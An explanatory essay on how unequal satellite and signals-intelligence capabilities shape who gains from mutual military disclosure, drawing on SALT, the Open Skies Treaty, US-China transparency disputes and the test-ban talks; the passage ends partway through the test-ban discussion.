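# Unequal national technical means and who gains from mutual disclosure

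## What national technical means are and how disclosure adds to them

National technical means (NTM) are a state's own tools for monitoring another state remotely and without its cooperation, such as satellites and signals interception. The term comes from nuclear arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union. Rivals sometimes also agree to tell each other about their forces, and one side may declare something the other photographed years before. The value of a declaration depends on what its receiver could already see, and rivals seldom have equally good NTM.

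When the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, the second treaty from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in Vienna on June 18, 1979, they also signed a memorandum that counted the weapons it covered. The memorandum lists 1,054 American and 1,398 Soviet launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), 656 American and 950 Soviet launchers for submarine missiles, and 574 American and 156 Soviet heavy bombers. Both sides reported the same categories for the same date. But American satellites had been photographing Soviet territory since 1960, and Washington had its own count. The United States "did not require (and did not rely upon)" the Soviet figures for verification, according to a history of the treaty from the Federation of American Scientists. The purpose of the shared list was to make sure both parties applied the rules in the same way.

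Some on the Soviet side learned about their own country from these talks. Anatoly Dobrynin, the long-serving Soviet ambassador in Washington, described this at a 1994 meeting of former officials, whose transcript Savranskaya and Welch (1994) prepared as *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*. He recalled that Soviet negotiators never volunteered a figure for their nuclear arms. They waited for the Americans to offer one and then accepted or corrected it, so that "all the numbers were American". He overstated the point, since the Soviet Union signed its own statement of numbers in 1979. His account also doesn't show that Moscow gained more from the exchange. The Soviet Union flew reconnaissance satellites too, and Dobrynin added that what his fellow diplomats knew about nuclear war came from American sources.

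### What the instruments can register

Cameras did the most to change what the US government knew. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, a history that draws on declassified files, describes how the American programmes divided the work. CORONA satellites, which first succeeded in August 1960, photographed huge areas and dropped their film back to Earth. Their pictures showed buildings, submarines and aircraft but little technical detail. GAMBIT satellites, from 1963, took close views of a few places, which analysts could use to calculate a missile's range or a bomber's load. By 1968 analysts could state flatly in an intelligence report that the Soviet Union had started no new ICBM complexes in the past year. They reasoned that CORONA would have shown any that existed. Such reasoning works for large, fixed objects that are photographed regularly, but much less well for anything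 small, mobile or under a roof.

Other sensors fill some of the gaps. Radar satellites send out their own pulses, so they can make images at night and through cloud. Infrared sensors detect heat, especially the exhaust of a rocket at launch. American Vela satellites watched for the flash of nuclear explosions in the atmosphere or in space, while seismic sensors on the ground pick up the shock of underground ones. Analysts can tell from a seismic record that a test took place and roughly how large it was, but not what the warhead was for.

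Signals intelligence is information from intercepted communications and other electronic emissions. In January 2026 the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, acknowledged one of its early sources of such intelligence. *Declassifying JUMPSEAT* (2026) describes satellites, launched from 1971 to 1987, that collected electronic emissions, communications and the instrument signals of foreign weapons. These instrument signals include telemetry, the measurements a missile radios to the ground during a test flight. A contractor's 1970 report, summarised by The Space Review, compared cameras with signals satellites for monitoring Soviet missile defences. According to the report, cameras would detect additional launch sites sooner, but signals satellites were better at detecting improvements in quality, such as a new radar or a new way of operating an old one.

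All these instruments detect objects and activity, but an object can have more than one purpose. In 1969 American officials were considering a ban on testing MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. A MIRV test releases several objects in space, as did the NRO's satellites when they ejected film capsules. Colonel Lew Allen of the NRO reviewed everything an observer could measure (time and place of release, drag, weight, propulsion) and concluded that none of it distinguished capsules from warheads well enough for a verifiable ban. Three years later, by then a general, he warned that a missile defence disguised as an air defence system would be very hard to identify from photographs, and that its builders could withhold telemetry.

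Readiness and software are harder still to observe. A photograph of a closed silo does not show whether the missile inside works or how fast its crew could fire it. Software has no shape to photograph, so it can be detected from outside only through its effects, such as a change in how a radar behaves, or through intercepted communications about it.

### The 1972 rules, and why Washington stayed vague

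In May 1972 the two countries signed the first SALT agreements: the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each side two missile defence sites, and an Interim Agreement that limited offensive missiles. Neither provided for inspectors on the ground. Both contained the same three promises, which appear in Article V of the Interim Agreement (*SALT I*, 1972). Each party would use the NTM at its disposal to check compliance, in a manner consistent with international law, would not interfere with the other's NTM, and would not use deliberate concealment that impeded verification by those means. The ban on concealment did not require changes to current practices of construction, assembly, conversion or overhaul (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *SALT I*), so a shipyard that already worked under a roof could continue to do so.

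In 1972 Moscow accepted observation from orbit, which was a large concession for a closed state. According to a text in the CIA's released files, it had disparaged President Eisenhower's 1955 Open Skies proposal, for monitored flights over each other's territory, as legalised espionage. Satellites revealed far more than those flights would have.

SALT II went further in fitting the rules to what sensors could detect. It barred the parties from encrypting telemetry where that would impede verification. Cameras could not count the warheads under a nose cone, so the treaty treated every missile of a given type as carrying MIRVs once either side had tested that type with them. It also banned the Soviet SS-16, because the missile seemed to share components with the shorter-range SS-20 and deployments of the two would have been hard to tell apart.

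The United States meanwhile would not admit that it had the satellites it relied on for verification. Richelson (2007), in *Declassifying the "Fact of" Satellite Reconnaissance*, traces this policy to President Kennedy, who feared that the Soviet Union, having shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, would try to interfere with satellites too, particularly if the United States boasted of them. In June 1972 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird wanted to acknowledge the satellites to reassure Congress that the new agreements were verifiable, but Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, refused. The United States did not publicly acknowledge that it photographed other countries from orbit until October 1, 1978, when President Carter did so while seeking support for SALT II. It did not acknowledge its signals satellites until 1996.

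As its opponents had predicted, almost nobody learned anything from Carter's admission. One paper in the files of the National Reconnaissance Office argued that acknowledging satellite reconnaissance would not persuade anyone to ratify a treaty, since everyone concerned already knew or assumed it existed. The paper warned that official confirmation, however, might force the Soviets or other countries to react and would weaken the rules protecting real secrets. A staff memorandum of September 1978, *Declassification of "Fact Of" Photographic Satellite Reconnaissance*, told NRO employees that the decision changed no other security rule and that they still could not mention even their agency's existence.

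The vagueness hid the satellites' weaknesses as well as their strengths. A rival that knows exactly what a camera misses can work out where to hide things, and by 1972 General Allen noted that the Soviets were increasingly using techniques to avoid satellite detection. But secrecy also let people in Washington overestimate what the satellites could do. The Space Review quotes an NRO officer whose main concern in the treaty preparations was "to moderate the patent optimism regarding verification". Other agencies, rather than the NRO, had been describing its satellites' abilities. So even the better-informed side in a disclosure agreement may misjudge how much it already knows.

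### Disclosure, verification and intelligence

Discussions of transparency often conflate disclosure, verification and intelligence. Disclosure is information that a state deliberately gives a rival through declarations, data exchanges, briefings or inspections it permits. Verification is checking whether a declaration is true or a promise has been kept. Intelligence here means information that a state collects without the other's consent. The 1972 agreements linked verification and intelligence by giving spy satellites a role in checking compliance. The spying predated the agreements, and its priorities hardly changed. Major Harold Coyle, who followed the talks for the NRO, expected collection to focus on threats to the United States "whether covered by treaty or not".

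New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons until it expired in 2026, had separate provisions for disclosure and for national technical means (NTM). The Nuclear Threat Initiative lists short-notice inspections, regular data exchanges, exhibitions of new weapon types and, as a distinct duty, non-interference with NTM. The disclosure was extensive. The European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* counts up to 18 inspections a year by each side and about 100 pages of data. Such inspections are both disclosure by the host and verification by the visitor. They can also provide intelligence, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* credits the New START inspections with helping American intelligence to understand Russian forces.

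Plans for AI combine the same elements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China locate the world's AI chips through a combination of mandatory reporting, state intelligence, public sources, monitoring of power use and challenge inspections. Pooling sources makes sense for finding chips, but it obscures what a government would learn from the mandatory reports if its intelligence services had already found most of the chips.

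Verification also doesn't require full knowledge. The Secure World Foundation's *Space and Verification* requires only that the United States detect violations that could alter its relative strategic position, and detect them in time to respond. A state can meet that standard and still lack much of the information that disclosure could provide.

### Capabilities and intentions

Nearly everything above concerns a rival's capabilities, and better information about those does not settle what the rival intends to do. In 1976 a panel known as Team B produced an alternative assessment of American intelligence data on Soviet strategic forces. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), the panel's report gave prominence to the view that Soviet modernisation proved Moscow was seeking the ability to strike first. The article questions whether even a theoretical first-strike capability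 would have brought Moscow any political gain. The dispute over Soviet modernisation was about what the missiles were for, so another year of photographs would not have ended it.

The 1994 transcript from Savranskaya and Welch leaves open the possibility that the Soviet Union could have disclosed its intentions instead. One participant thought that if Moscow had said it was interested only in deterrence, some Americans would have called this a lie, but a discussion could have begun. Dobrynin believed that many issues could have been solved on the spot if each side had known that the other did not intend a first strike. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, had not much feared a surprise attack, but he did fear that in a crisis Soviet leaders might misread American intentions or the balance of forces and decide that they would be better off striking first. A declaration made in calm times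 would not have removed that danger. Dobrynin also said that he and his fellow diplomats did not know their own country's military doctrine, so they could hardly have explained it.

### Added information

A useful measure of disclosure has to subtract what the receiver knew beforehand. Added information is what disclosure tells the receiver beyond what it already knew. Information theory gives this an exact form. Let *X* be the fact in question, *K* the receiver's existing knowledge and *D* the disclosure. Then

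added information = H(*X* | *K*) − H(*X* | *K*, *D*)

where H is the uncertainty that remains, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities.

In an invented example, state A has good satellites and knows that state B has between 1,390 and 1,410 launchers, which leaves 21 possibilities. State B has poor surveillance and knows only that A has between 900 and 1,200, which leaves 301. If every value in each range is equally likely and both states truthfully declare their exact totals, A gains about 4.4 bits of information and B about 8.2. Both states disclose the same type of figure, but B learns nearly twice as much by this measure.

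This assumes that the declarations are truthful. A can reject any figure from B that falls outside A's own narrow range of estimates, but B would have to accept almost any figure from A or distrust them all. If B expects A to lie, A's declaration may add very little. A state that knows less therefore has more to learn from disclosure but is less able to tell whether it has learned anything.

The number of bits a disclosure conveys also doesn't measure how useful it is. During the SALT talks, some American defence technologists insisted that the Soviet SA-5, an anti-aircraft missile, could be upgraded to shoot down ballistic missiles. In June 1970 a Soviet official conceded that the upgrade would require replacing virtually all of the system's components. The CIA's analysts learned almost nothing from this, because the agency had been saying so for years. But Sayre Stevens, a CIA official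 who was there, recalled that the admission largely ended the dispute in Washington. Whether a state gains from disclosure depends on what it can do with the information and on who inside its government was still in doubt.

When two sides with unequal prior knowledge disclose equally, the side that sees less gains more new information. One opposing view is that openness serves the stronger power whatever the weaker one learns. Another is that a closed country gains least, because it can already learn about the open one without disclosure.

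## The case that disclosure mainly helps the weaker side

Set out step by step, the argument that equal disclosure favours the less informed side runs as follows:

1. The stronger power's satellites and intercepts already show it much of what the weaker power has.
2. The weaker power's own means show it much less about the stronger.
3. If both sides disclose the same things, each receives whatever it did not know before, and the weaker side had more left to find out.
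4. The weaker side therefore learns more.

In this argument, the "stronger" side is the one better able to monitor the other. The state with better satellites often has larger forces too, but the argument depends only on the satellites. It concludes only that the weaker side learns more from mutual disclosure. Using it to argue against disclosure requires the further claim that what the weaker side learns harms the stronger side.

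### An example with 100 facts

Suppose that each side has 100 facts about its forces that the other would like to know, all equally important. The stronger side, A, already knows 80 of B's facts. The weaker side, B, knows 40 of A's. Both then disclose everything, truthfully, so A learns 20 new facts and B learns 60. If every fact that one side gains is an equal loss to the other, A's balance is

20 − 60 = −40

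and B's is +40. In general, if each side has *N* facts, A knows a share *a* of B's, and B knows a share *b* of A's, then A's balance is

*N*(1 − *a*) − *N*(1 − *b*) = *N*(*b* − *a*)

The balance depends only on the difference in what the two sides already know about each other. Two rivals that each know 80 of the other's facts break even, as do two that each know 10. If A launches better satellites and now knows 90 of B's facts, A's balance falls to −50 because B has less left to disclose.

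Counting facts gives each one the same weight, although one of the 20 that A lacks could matter more than all 60 that B lacks. A's negative balance also depends on treating the exchange as zero-sum. If giving away a fact harms A only a fraction *c* as much as learning a new one helps it, A's balance is 20 − 60*c*, which is positive whenever *c* is below one third. For some facts *c* may even be negative, because a state that is not preparing an attack would usually want its rival to know that.

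A also cannot fully check whether B's declaration is honest. It can compare the declaration with the 80 facts it already knows, but it cannot verify the 20 that would be new to it. If B withholds those 20 while A discloses everything, A's balance drops to −60.

### What American critics say about China

American critics of military exchanges with China have mostly implied this argument rather than stated it. *U.S.-China Military-to-Military Relations* (Campbell, 2021), a briefing for Congress, comes closest to stating it when it reports the view of people who want fewer contacts between the two armed forces. They judge that the balance of benefits "weighs heavily in China's favor" because the two sides differ so much in military strength and transparency. Campbell doesn't name these critics. Her account doesn't mention satellites, and it at most implies the premise that Washington already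 sees enough of China's forces.

Critics have complained for decades that China does not reciprocate. In December 2001 Senator Bob Smith and Representative Dana Rohrabacher wrote to Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld that exchanges with China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), lacked reciprocity and gave the PLA militarily useful information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts*. Congress had already acted on the same worry in 1999, when it barred any contact that would create a security risk through "inappropriate exposure" of the PLA to 12 areas, including nuclear operations, advanced logistics, and surveillance and reconnaissance.

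Visits caused similar resentment. Chinese hosts repeatedly showed American officers outdated equipment at the same bases, while the United States often flew its Chinese guests to aircraft carriers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Briefing Chinese Officials Cyber Really Accomplishes*. In 2014 American officials briefed China on the makeup and command of their cyber forces and on US policy on escalation. The Jamestown Foundation's *Cyber Transparency for Thee, But Not For Me* complained that China had not responded in kind. Lawfare's *Thoughts on USG Candor to China on Cyber* also doubted that China would reciprocate, but suggested that the United States had given away little that was new.

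These complaints are all about unequal disclosure, which is a different problem. In the example, A's balance is −60 if it discloses everything and B discloses nothing new, and full reciprocity would improve it only to −40. A critic who accepted the whole argument, including the zero-sum part, would object even to a fair exchange rather than ask for one.

Yet American officials regularly and publicly urged Beijing to be more open about its nuclear arsenal, believing that this alone would help stabilise relations, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012). The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency also spent about $5 million over 15 years on 22 meetings of an unofficial dialogue with China on nuclear policy, which Roberts (2020) reviewed in *Taking Stock* with other American and Chinese participants. The agency stopped paying in 2019, after Chinese participation had declined and Americans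 had grown frustrated that China would not agree to official talks. Such a long effort suggests that the American government did not think it already had the information it was seeking.

Satellites, though, are bad at providing much of the information the Americans wanted. Richard Lawless, a Pentagon official, told Congress in 2007 that without an adequate explanation of China's growing forces, the United States was left "having to assume the most dangerous intent a capability offers". The unofficial dialogue did sometimes supply explanations. Roberts recalls that in 2008 the American participants learned of a high-level Chinese review of whether to keep, drop or qualify the country's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Their Chinese counterparts told them that Party leaders had decided to deal with any weakness first by improving the quality of the force, since a large increase in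 numbers would not fit with China's "peaceful rise". Satellites could not have observed that debate, so the premise that the stronger power already sees much is more convincing for missiles and ships than for plans.

There is also some evidence that China still had things to learn. In 2014 its navy sent four ships to RIMPAC, an American-led exercise off Hawaii, as invited participants. It also sent an intelligence-collection ship, which stayed just outside Hawaii's territorial sea. Beijing presumably expected that ship to collect information the hosts would not show the invited crews.

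### Equal terms: the Treaty on Open Skies

In 2014 the American and Chinese defence ministries signed a memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities and observing each other's exercises. Its measures were voluntary, according to Campbell, so it is a weak test of what happens when both sides have to disclose on equal terms. The Treaty on Open Skies, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, is a better test because every member could fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over any part of another member's territory and had to accept the same flights over its own. President George H. W. Bush had revived Eisenhower's 1955 idea in 1989, and the members now included the NATO countries, Russia and several other former Warsaw Pact members. The United States agreed to accept up to 42 flights a year, as did Russia and Belarus jointly.

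The negotiators argued at length about how much the flights should reveal. NATO wanted photographs with a ground resolution of 7.5 centimetres and the Soviet Union proposed 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2000 report *The Open Skies Treaty*. For radar, NATO asked for 3 metres and the Soviet Union for 10. They settled on the Soviet figure for photography and NATO's figure for radar. A photograph at 30 centimetres lets an analyst tell a tank from a truck, but usually not one model of tank from another. Radar at 3 metres shows buildings and very large equipment but not individual vehicles. All members agreed to ban signals intelligence on the flights.

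The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence and Security Implications of the Treaty on Open Skies* (1993) gives the reasons for these limits. Soviet officers knew that American satellites already took sharper pictures than any the treaty would allow, but they resisted letting pictures of that quality spread to all the other members. The East European governments no longer wanted to depend on Moscow for sensors and insisted that everyone have access to equally good ones. Since the United States would not export its most advanced sensors, nobody could use them on the flights. Washington even had to have a radar specially developed that was reliable but low enough in quality to export.

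A ceiling of this kind reduces A's net loss in the 100-fact example. Suppose each side learns the most visible facts about the other first, and the permitted cameras reveal only the 50 most visible. A already knows all 50 and learns nothing. B knows 40 of them and learns 10. The exchange is more lopsided than before because A gains nothing, but A's balance is now −10 instead of −40.

The Senate reached similar conclusions. According to *The Importance of the Open Skies Treaty*, Woolf's 2019 testimony to Congress, experts and officials at hearings in September 1992 broadly agreed that the United States would not acquire much new information from its flights. The Intelligence Committee formally found in May 1993 that the treaty would bring the United States no significant information gains unless the treaty's members approved better sensors. It said such gains might once have been an American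 goal, "but they were not achieved". It also expected the flights to compromise little or no sensitive defence information beyond what the government was prepared to disclose. It recommended that after the first year or two the United States fly less than its full quota unless a flight was clearly likely to produce something significant.

Ambassador John Hawes, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the greatest gains would go to the many members that had no NTM. He did not dispute that the United States would learn little. A Defense Department witness warned that some of these countries would be able to observe the United States from the air for the first time. Until then, their best satellite source had been commercial pictures from the French SPOT system. But Hawes, testifying to the Foreign Relations Committee, called the United States "a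 major indirect beneficiary" of what the other members would learn and of the confidence and security this would give them.

The first year's flight plan suggests that he had judged the demand correctly. Members planned 28 flights over Russia and Belarus, only eight of them by the United States. No NATO country asked to fly over another. Only Russia and Belarus asked to fly over the United States, and they asked for four flights. The countries without satellites mainly wanted to look at Russia, and most of them were American allies or hoped to be on good terms with Washington. Much of the treaty's value to the United States lay in what these third countries learned about Russia, which the two-sided example leaves out because it covers only what A and B learn about each other.

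### Pictures that a government can show

The flights also gave the United States photographs it could share more freely than its satellite pictures, even when both showed the same tanks. Publishing a secret satellite picture reveals how good the satellite is. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2000 that Washington was often wary of releasing such pictures for that reason, but could use similar ones from a treaty flight in international diplomacy. Open Skies photographs came from commercially available cameras with a known resolution, so showing them revealed no secret capabilities.

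Other governments also had more reason to believe the images. The observed country had officials on the aircraft and received the images too. Technicians downloaded digital images with certified equipment so that nobody could alter them after the flight. According to one analysis that Woolf quotes, every member knows "when, where and how every single picture is taken, and that it is unaltered". The observed country could dispute what a picture meant, but would have had trouble dismissing it as a forgery.

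Ukraine is the main example. In 2014, at its request, the United States and its partners flew along the Ukrainian border to monitor Russian troops massed on the other side. Lavikainen (2020), in *Turbulence in arms control*, counts 22 flights over Russian territory during the first phase of that war and considers the ability to share information openly about unusual military activity the treaty's most significant advantage. In December 2018, after Russia had attacked Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait, another special flight took place over Ukraine. The Pentagon said its timing was meant to reaffirm American commitment to the country, so the flight was at least as much a political signal as a search for information.

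A photograph of troops that American satellites had already found gives the United States no new information, but Washington could use it to convince an ally that might otherwise have had to take American claims on trust. Some analysts think commercial satellite images can now serve this purpose. The treaty's supporters reply that those images may not cover the places members care about and that someone could have altered them.

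### The dispute over Russia's cameras

In 1992 almost everyone assumed that Russia, with satellites of its own, would learn as little from the flights as the United States. Critics challenged that assumption when Russia replaced film with digital cameras, first on flights over Europe in 2014. In February 2016 Russia applied to use them on flights over the United States. The next month Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a House hearing that the volume of data and the processing it allowed would give Russia "incredible foundational intelligence" on American bases, ports and infrastructure. Defense News reported that he called this "a significant advantage". At the same hearing Representative Mike Turner said that Russia was learning more from the United States than the United States was from Russia, which is the conclusion of the numbered argument.

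Admiral Cecil Haney, head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, also worried that the treaty had become "a critical component of Russia's intelligence collection capability". The Stimson Center quoted him in a 2016 defence of the treaty. But according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia's Open Skies Flights Prompt DIA "Concern"*, Haney had told Congress in early 2015 that the flights were not affecting his command significantly, any more than they had since 2002.

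Other officers disagreed about whether the cameras were a significant concern for American nuclear forces, a question Representative Mike Coffman asked in writing after a hearing in March 2016. Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, who ran the Navy's strategic missile programme, replied that they were not. He wrote that the pictures were about as sharp as commercial satellite images and that what Russia gained was "of only incremental value" on top of its other intelligence. General Robin Rand, the commander of the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, warned in his reply that Russia could keep the raw data and later sharpen the images beyond the treaty's limit. The Federation of American Scientists published both replies.

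Benedict's answer uses the right measure because it subtracts what Russia could already see. Commercial satellite imagery also supports it. The Stimson Center pointed out that anyone could buy satellite pictures with a resolution of 25 centimetres, slightly better than the treaty allowed. Stewart's side could reply that, as Woolf reports, some officials thought the flights could help Russia make up for weaknesses in its own satellites. If those weaknesses were serious, the same photographs would have added much more. Stewart preferred to discuss his concerns in closed hearings, so outsiders cannot tell how serious they were.

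The treaty's defenders argued that Russia gained little from the flights because commercial pictures were just as good, but also that America's allies gained a lot because commercial pictures were no substitute. Both claims can be true only because Russia also had its own satellites, while most of the allies had none.

The United States meanwhile made poor use of its own flights. It completed only 64% of those it had scheduled over Russia in 2017, according to a letter from Defense Secretary James Mattis that Woolf cites. Its aircraft, nearly 60 years old by 2019, kept breaking down and still carried film cameras. The Stimson Center's article blamed the Pentagon for the cameras. Officials had ordered a digital upgrade in 2012, but the department did not ask companies for proposals until 2015, even though the work would have cost perhaps $45 million. The Pentagon may have been unwilling to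 spend more because it expected to learn little from the flights. Even so, the United States made nearly three times as many flights over Russia as Russia made over the United States, according to State Department figures in the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021). It probably would not have flown so often if it had wanted only new information. Many of the flights carried officers from allied countries or Ukraine, and reassuring them was part of the purpose.

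On May 22, 2020, the United States announced that it would leave the treaty, and it did so six months later. It accused Russia of restricting flights, for example by limiting those over the heavily armed Kaliningrad region to 500 kilometres. It also said that Russia was using the images to plan possible strikes on critical infrastructure, though Lavikainen notes that it published no evidence for this. Russia then demanded that the remaining members stop sharing their images with Washington, while expecting to keep flying over American bases in their territory. The others refused. Russia began its own withdrawal on January 15, 2021, and was out by the end of that year. If disclosure mainly helps the weaker side, Moscow had little reason to care who passed pictures of Russia to the country with the best satellites. It may have objected on principle to disclosing to a state that no longer reciprocated.

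### Which premises the treaty supports

The treaty's history gives good support to the idea that the stronger power already sees much. American officials said so before ratification, and the country's later neglect of its aircraft is consistent with it. But the treaty showed the United States little new partly because the negotiators capped the cameras at a level American satellites had long surpassed. The United States might have learned more from NATO's first proposal, which would have allowed sensors such as air samplers that can detect chemical work inside a building. A well-informed state gains little from disclosure of what it can already see, but it could still gain a good deal from disclosure of the rest.

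The evidence also supports the claim that the less informed side learns more, but mainly for countries with no satellites. The evidence on Russia is mixed. In 1992 officials saw no important gap between Russian and American knowledge, and by 2016 officials disagreed about whether one had opened. Equal rights did not produce equal disclosure. How much each side learned depended on what it already knew, who had bought new cameras, whose aircraft could fly, and which areas the host had restricted.

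The Open Skies Treaty counts most strongly against the assumption that the stronger side loses from whatever others learn. Successive American governments stayed in the treaty for almost two decades after it took effect, knowing that others learned more from it than they did, because many of those others were friends. That reason would not apply to a two-sided agreement with China, where only a rival would learn about American forces. But China has reconnaissance satellites too, so in this respect it is more like Russia than the countries that gained most from Open Skies. Anyone applying the argument to China would have to show how much less China sees of American forces than the United States sees of Chinese ones.

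## The case that disclosure mainly helps the stronger side

Chinese military writers have long argued that openness between unequal powers serves the stronger one, meaning the side with the more powerful forces, however good its satellites are. Their concern is deterrence. A strong state deters attackers by showing its forces, but a weak state that did the same would reveal how little it had. It relies instead on strategic ambiguity, which means leaving rivals unsure of the weak state's strength so that the doubt deters them. Equal openness would therefore remove the weak state's protection without taking away anything the strong state depends on.

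*China's Emerging Debate on Military Transparency* (Kardon, 2010) collects several statements of this view. Lu Yin, a researcher at the PLA's National Defense University, wrote in 2009 that "transparency is in favor of the strong, as deterrence", and that stronger countries use it to pressure or even bully weak ones. In 2007 the state-run China Daily described low transparency as a way for weaker states to protect themselves, "by being ambiguous rather than specific". Major General Luo Yuan of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences concluded that a country should decide how open to be based on the international situation at the time.

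*The Science of Military Strategy*, an authoritative PLA text edited by Peng Guangqian and Yao Youzhi, allows a state to publish its policies and even its strength as long as no military secrets leak. It also recommends parades, joint exercises and military visits as ways to show an enemy the state's deterrent. The book treats openness as a tool for a state that has strength to show.

Teng Jianqun of the China Institute of International Studies described two dangers of disclosure for a weaker state in *Strategic Transparency* (2012), an article in the Chinese weekly Beijing Review. The first is that a rival will stop overestimating the weaker state. Teng illustrated this with a story from the novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, in which Zhuge Liang defeats a formidable enemy by making it believe that an empty fortress is full of ambushes. The second is that a rival will learn what to attack.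 Teng concluded that if a country with only a minimal nuclear force made its arsenal known, this would "undoubtedly invalidate that deterrent".

A state bluffs by hiding how many weapons it has and protects them by hiding where they are. Suppose a weak state has 20 mobile missiles and 200 shelters to move them between. An attacker that does not know which shelters hold missiles has to hit all 200 to be sure of destroying every missile, but an attacker that knows has to hit only 20. Learning only the total would not shorten the target list, though it would let the attacker estimate how many missiles would survive a smaller attack. Teng's conclusion is therefore more convincing for locations than for totals, and a state can disclose totals alone, as the United States did for its submarine missile launchers in the SALT II memorandum.

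### Openness about intentions

Chinese officials have preferred to be open about China's intentions. Kardon notes that they deflect questions about the types and numbers of the country's nuclear weapons by pointing to its published doctrine. The core of that doctrine is the no-first-use pledge China made after its first nuclear test in 1964. Teng argued that, given this pledge, the number and deployment of China's bombs matter little.

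Two Chinese scholars, Zhu Mingzhuan and Bo Yan, gave fuller reasons in a paper for a project that brought Chinese and Western arms control experts together. The project's organiser, an American group, described it in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chinese Perspectives on Transparency and Security* (2003). Zhu and Bo held that not knowing a rival's intentions is more dangerous than not knowing its weapons. They conceded that China disclosed relatively little about its weapons, but argued that weaker states need ambiguity to create doubt in stronger rivals. In their view, a state may keep its capabilities secret, but one that lies destroys its reputation and so harms its own interests.

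A rival has trouble checking a pledge of this kind, because no satellite can observe a decision that leaders have not yet taken. The Union of Concerned Scientists acknowledged that many Western analysts dismiss the no-first-use pledge as propaganda. The group suggested that states could make their intentions more credible by giving a rival access to their officers, military academies and policy conferences. Visitors could then judge whether the people who make and carry out policy act in line with the declarations. That would take far more openness than a written pledge. The unofficial dialogue that Roberts reviewed offered a little of this access.

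Chinese participants in the project also considered China more transparent than the United States, contrary to the usual complaint. They based this on American politicians' support for Taiwan and talk of a "China threat", which made Washington's intentions look hostile or unclear to them.

### Why the last 20 facts may matter most

The Chinese writers whom Kardon quotes don't discuss satellites, but their reasoning exposes a weakness in the argument that disclosure favours the less informed side. In the example with 100 facts, A's balance was −40 because full disclosure gave it 20 new facts and gave B 60, all counted equally. But the 20 facts that A lacks are not a random sample. They are the ones that B managed to keep from A's satellites with roofs, tunnels and mobile launchers, and B presumably worked hardest to hide whatever would hurt it most. Suppose that each of them counts five times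 as much as an ordinary fact. A then gains 20 × 5 = 100 and gives up 60, so its balance is

100 − 60 = +40

In general, if each hidden fact has weight *w*, A's balance is 20*w* − 60, which is positive whenever *w* is above 3.

Some of the 60 facts that B lacks may be just as important. If 10 of them also count five times, B gains 10 × 5 + 50 = 100 and the two sides break even. A defender of the Chinese view could reply that the same kind of fact is worth more to the side that can act on it. If A has thousands of warheads and B has only a few missiles, A can use the locations of B's missiles to plan an attack that destroys them all. B could do much less with the locations of A's missiles, because it has too few of its own to destroy them. Military strength therefore affects who gains, but the count of facts leaves it out.

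The result also depends on whether disclosure covers the hidden facts. If B can withhold them, A gains nothing from their greater importance. The Open Skies flights, whose cameras were limited in resolution, revealed few such facts, but an agreement that opened missile shelters would reveal some of the most important. B might learn more facts than A from such an agreement and still end up less safe.

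### What Beijing says now

Current official statements are milder than Lu Yin's but draw on the same ideas. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper published by China's State Council Information Office in November 2025, says that states should practise nuclear transparency voluntarily and according to their own conditions. It says that "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance" at present, and calls China's no-first-use policy the most practical transparency measure. It also lists some confidence-building measures, such as the advance notice China gave other countries before launching an ICBM into the Pacific in September 2024.

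The following April, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), which described the country as practising "maximum nuclear transparency without compromising national security". The ministry also warned that "inappropriate transparency may also undermine strategic stability", but did not define "inappropriate" or explain how the harm would come about. One plausible mechanism is that a state whose small nuclear force becomes easier to destroy has more reason to build extra missiles, or to launch early in a crisis. The ministry did argue that nuclear states differ in openness because the size of their forces, their strategies and their security environments differ so much. Elsewhere in the report, it described China's nuclear force as "nowhere near" that of the United States or Russia.

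The ministry's examples of openness mostly display strength or restraint. On September 3, 2025, China paraded land-, sea- and air-launched nuclear missiles together for the first time. The ministry named five types but gave no numbers for any of them. The parade follows the advice in *The Science of Military Strategy* on displaying force. In March 2026, China took ambassadors and other representatives of nearly 20 countries to an old nuclear facility in Chongqing that it had stopped building when it was 85% complete. The visit gave the diplomats evidence of past restraint but little information about the present arsenal.

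### National intelligence in the test-ban talks

China had to deal with unequal NTM when it helped negotiate the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva from 1994 to 1996. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It provides for an International Monitoring System, a worldwide network of stations that detect shock waves in the ground, sea and air and sample the air for radioactive traces. All members share its data. A member that suspects a secret test can request an on-site inspection, and the negotiators disagreed about what evidence could support the request.

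The United States wanted to allow any evidence, including its own intelligence. According to Johnson (2009), in *Unfinished Business*, a history by a researcher who reported on the talks from Geneva, American diplomats often argued that the discovery of Iraq's well-developed nuclear programme in 1991 had shown that nobody could rely on international monitoring alone. China and Pakistan wanted to exclude NTM altogether. Both said they had been victims of false American intelligence, and China's ambassador, Sha Zukang, objected to a "self-assumed mandate" to police the world. China accepted that states could operate their own NTM but considered them "inherently selective, arbitrary and subjective". Many non-aligned countries also disliked a form of verification that only a few states possessed. Russia would have allowed some national data, provided it did not come from intercepted communications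 or spies.

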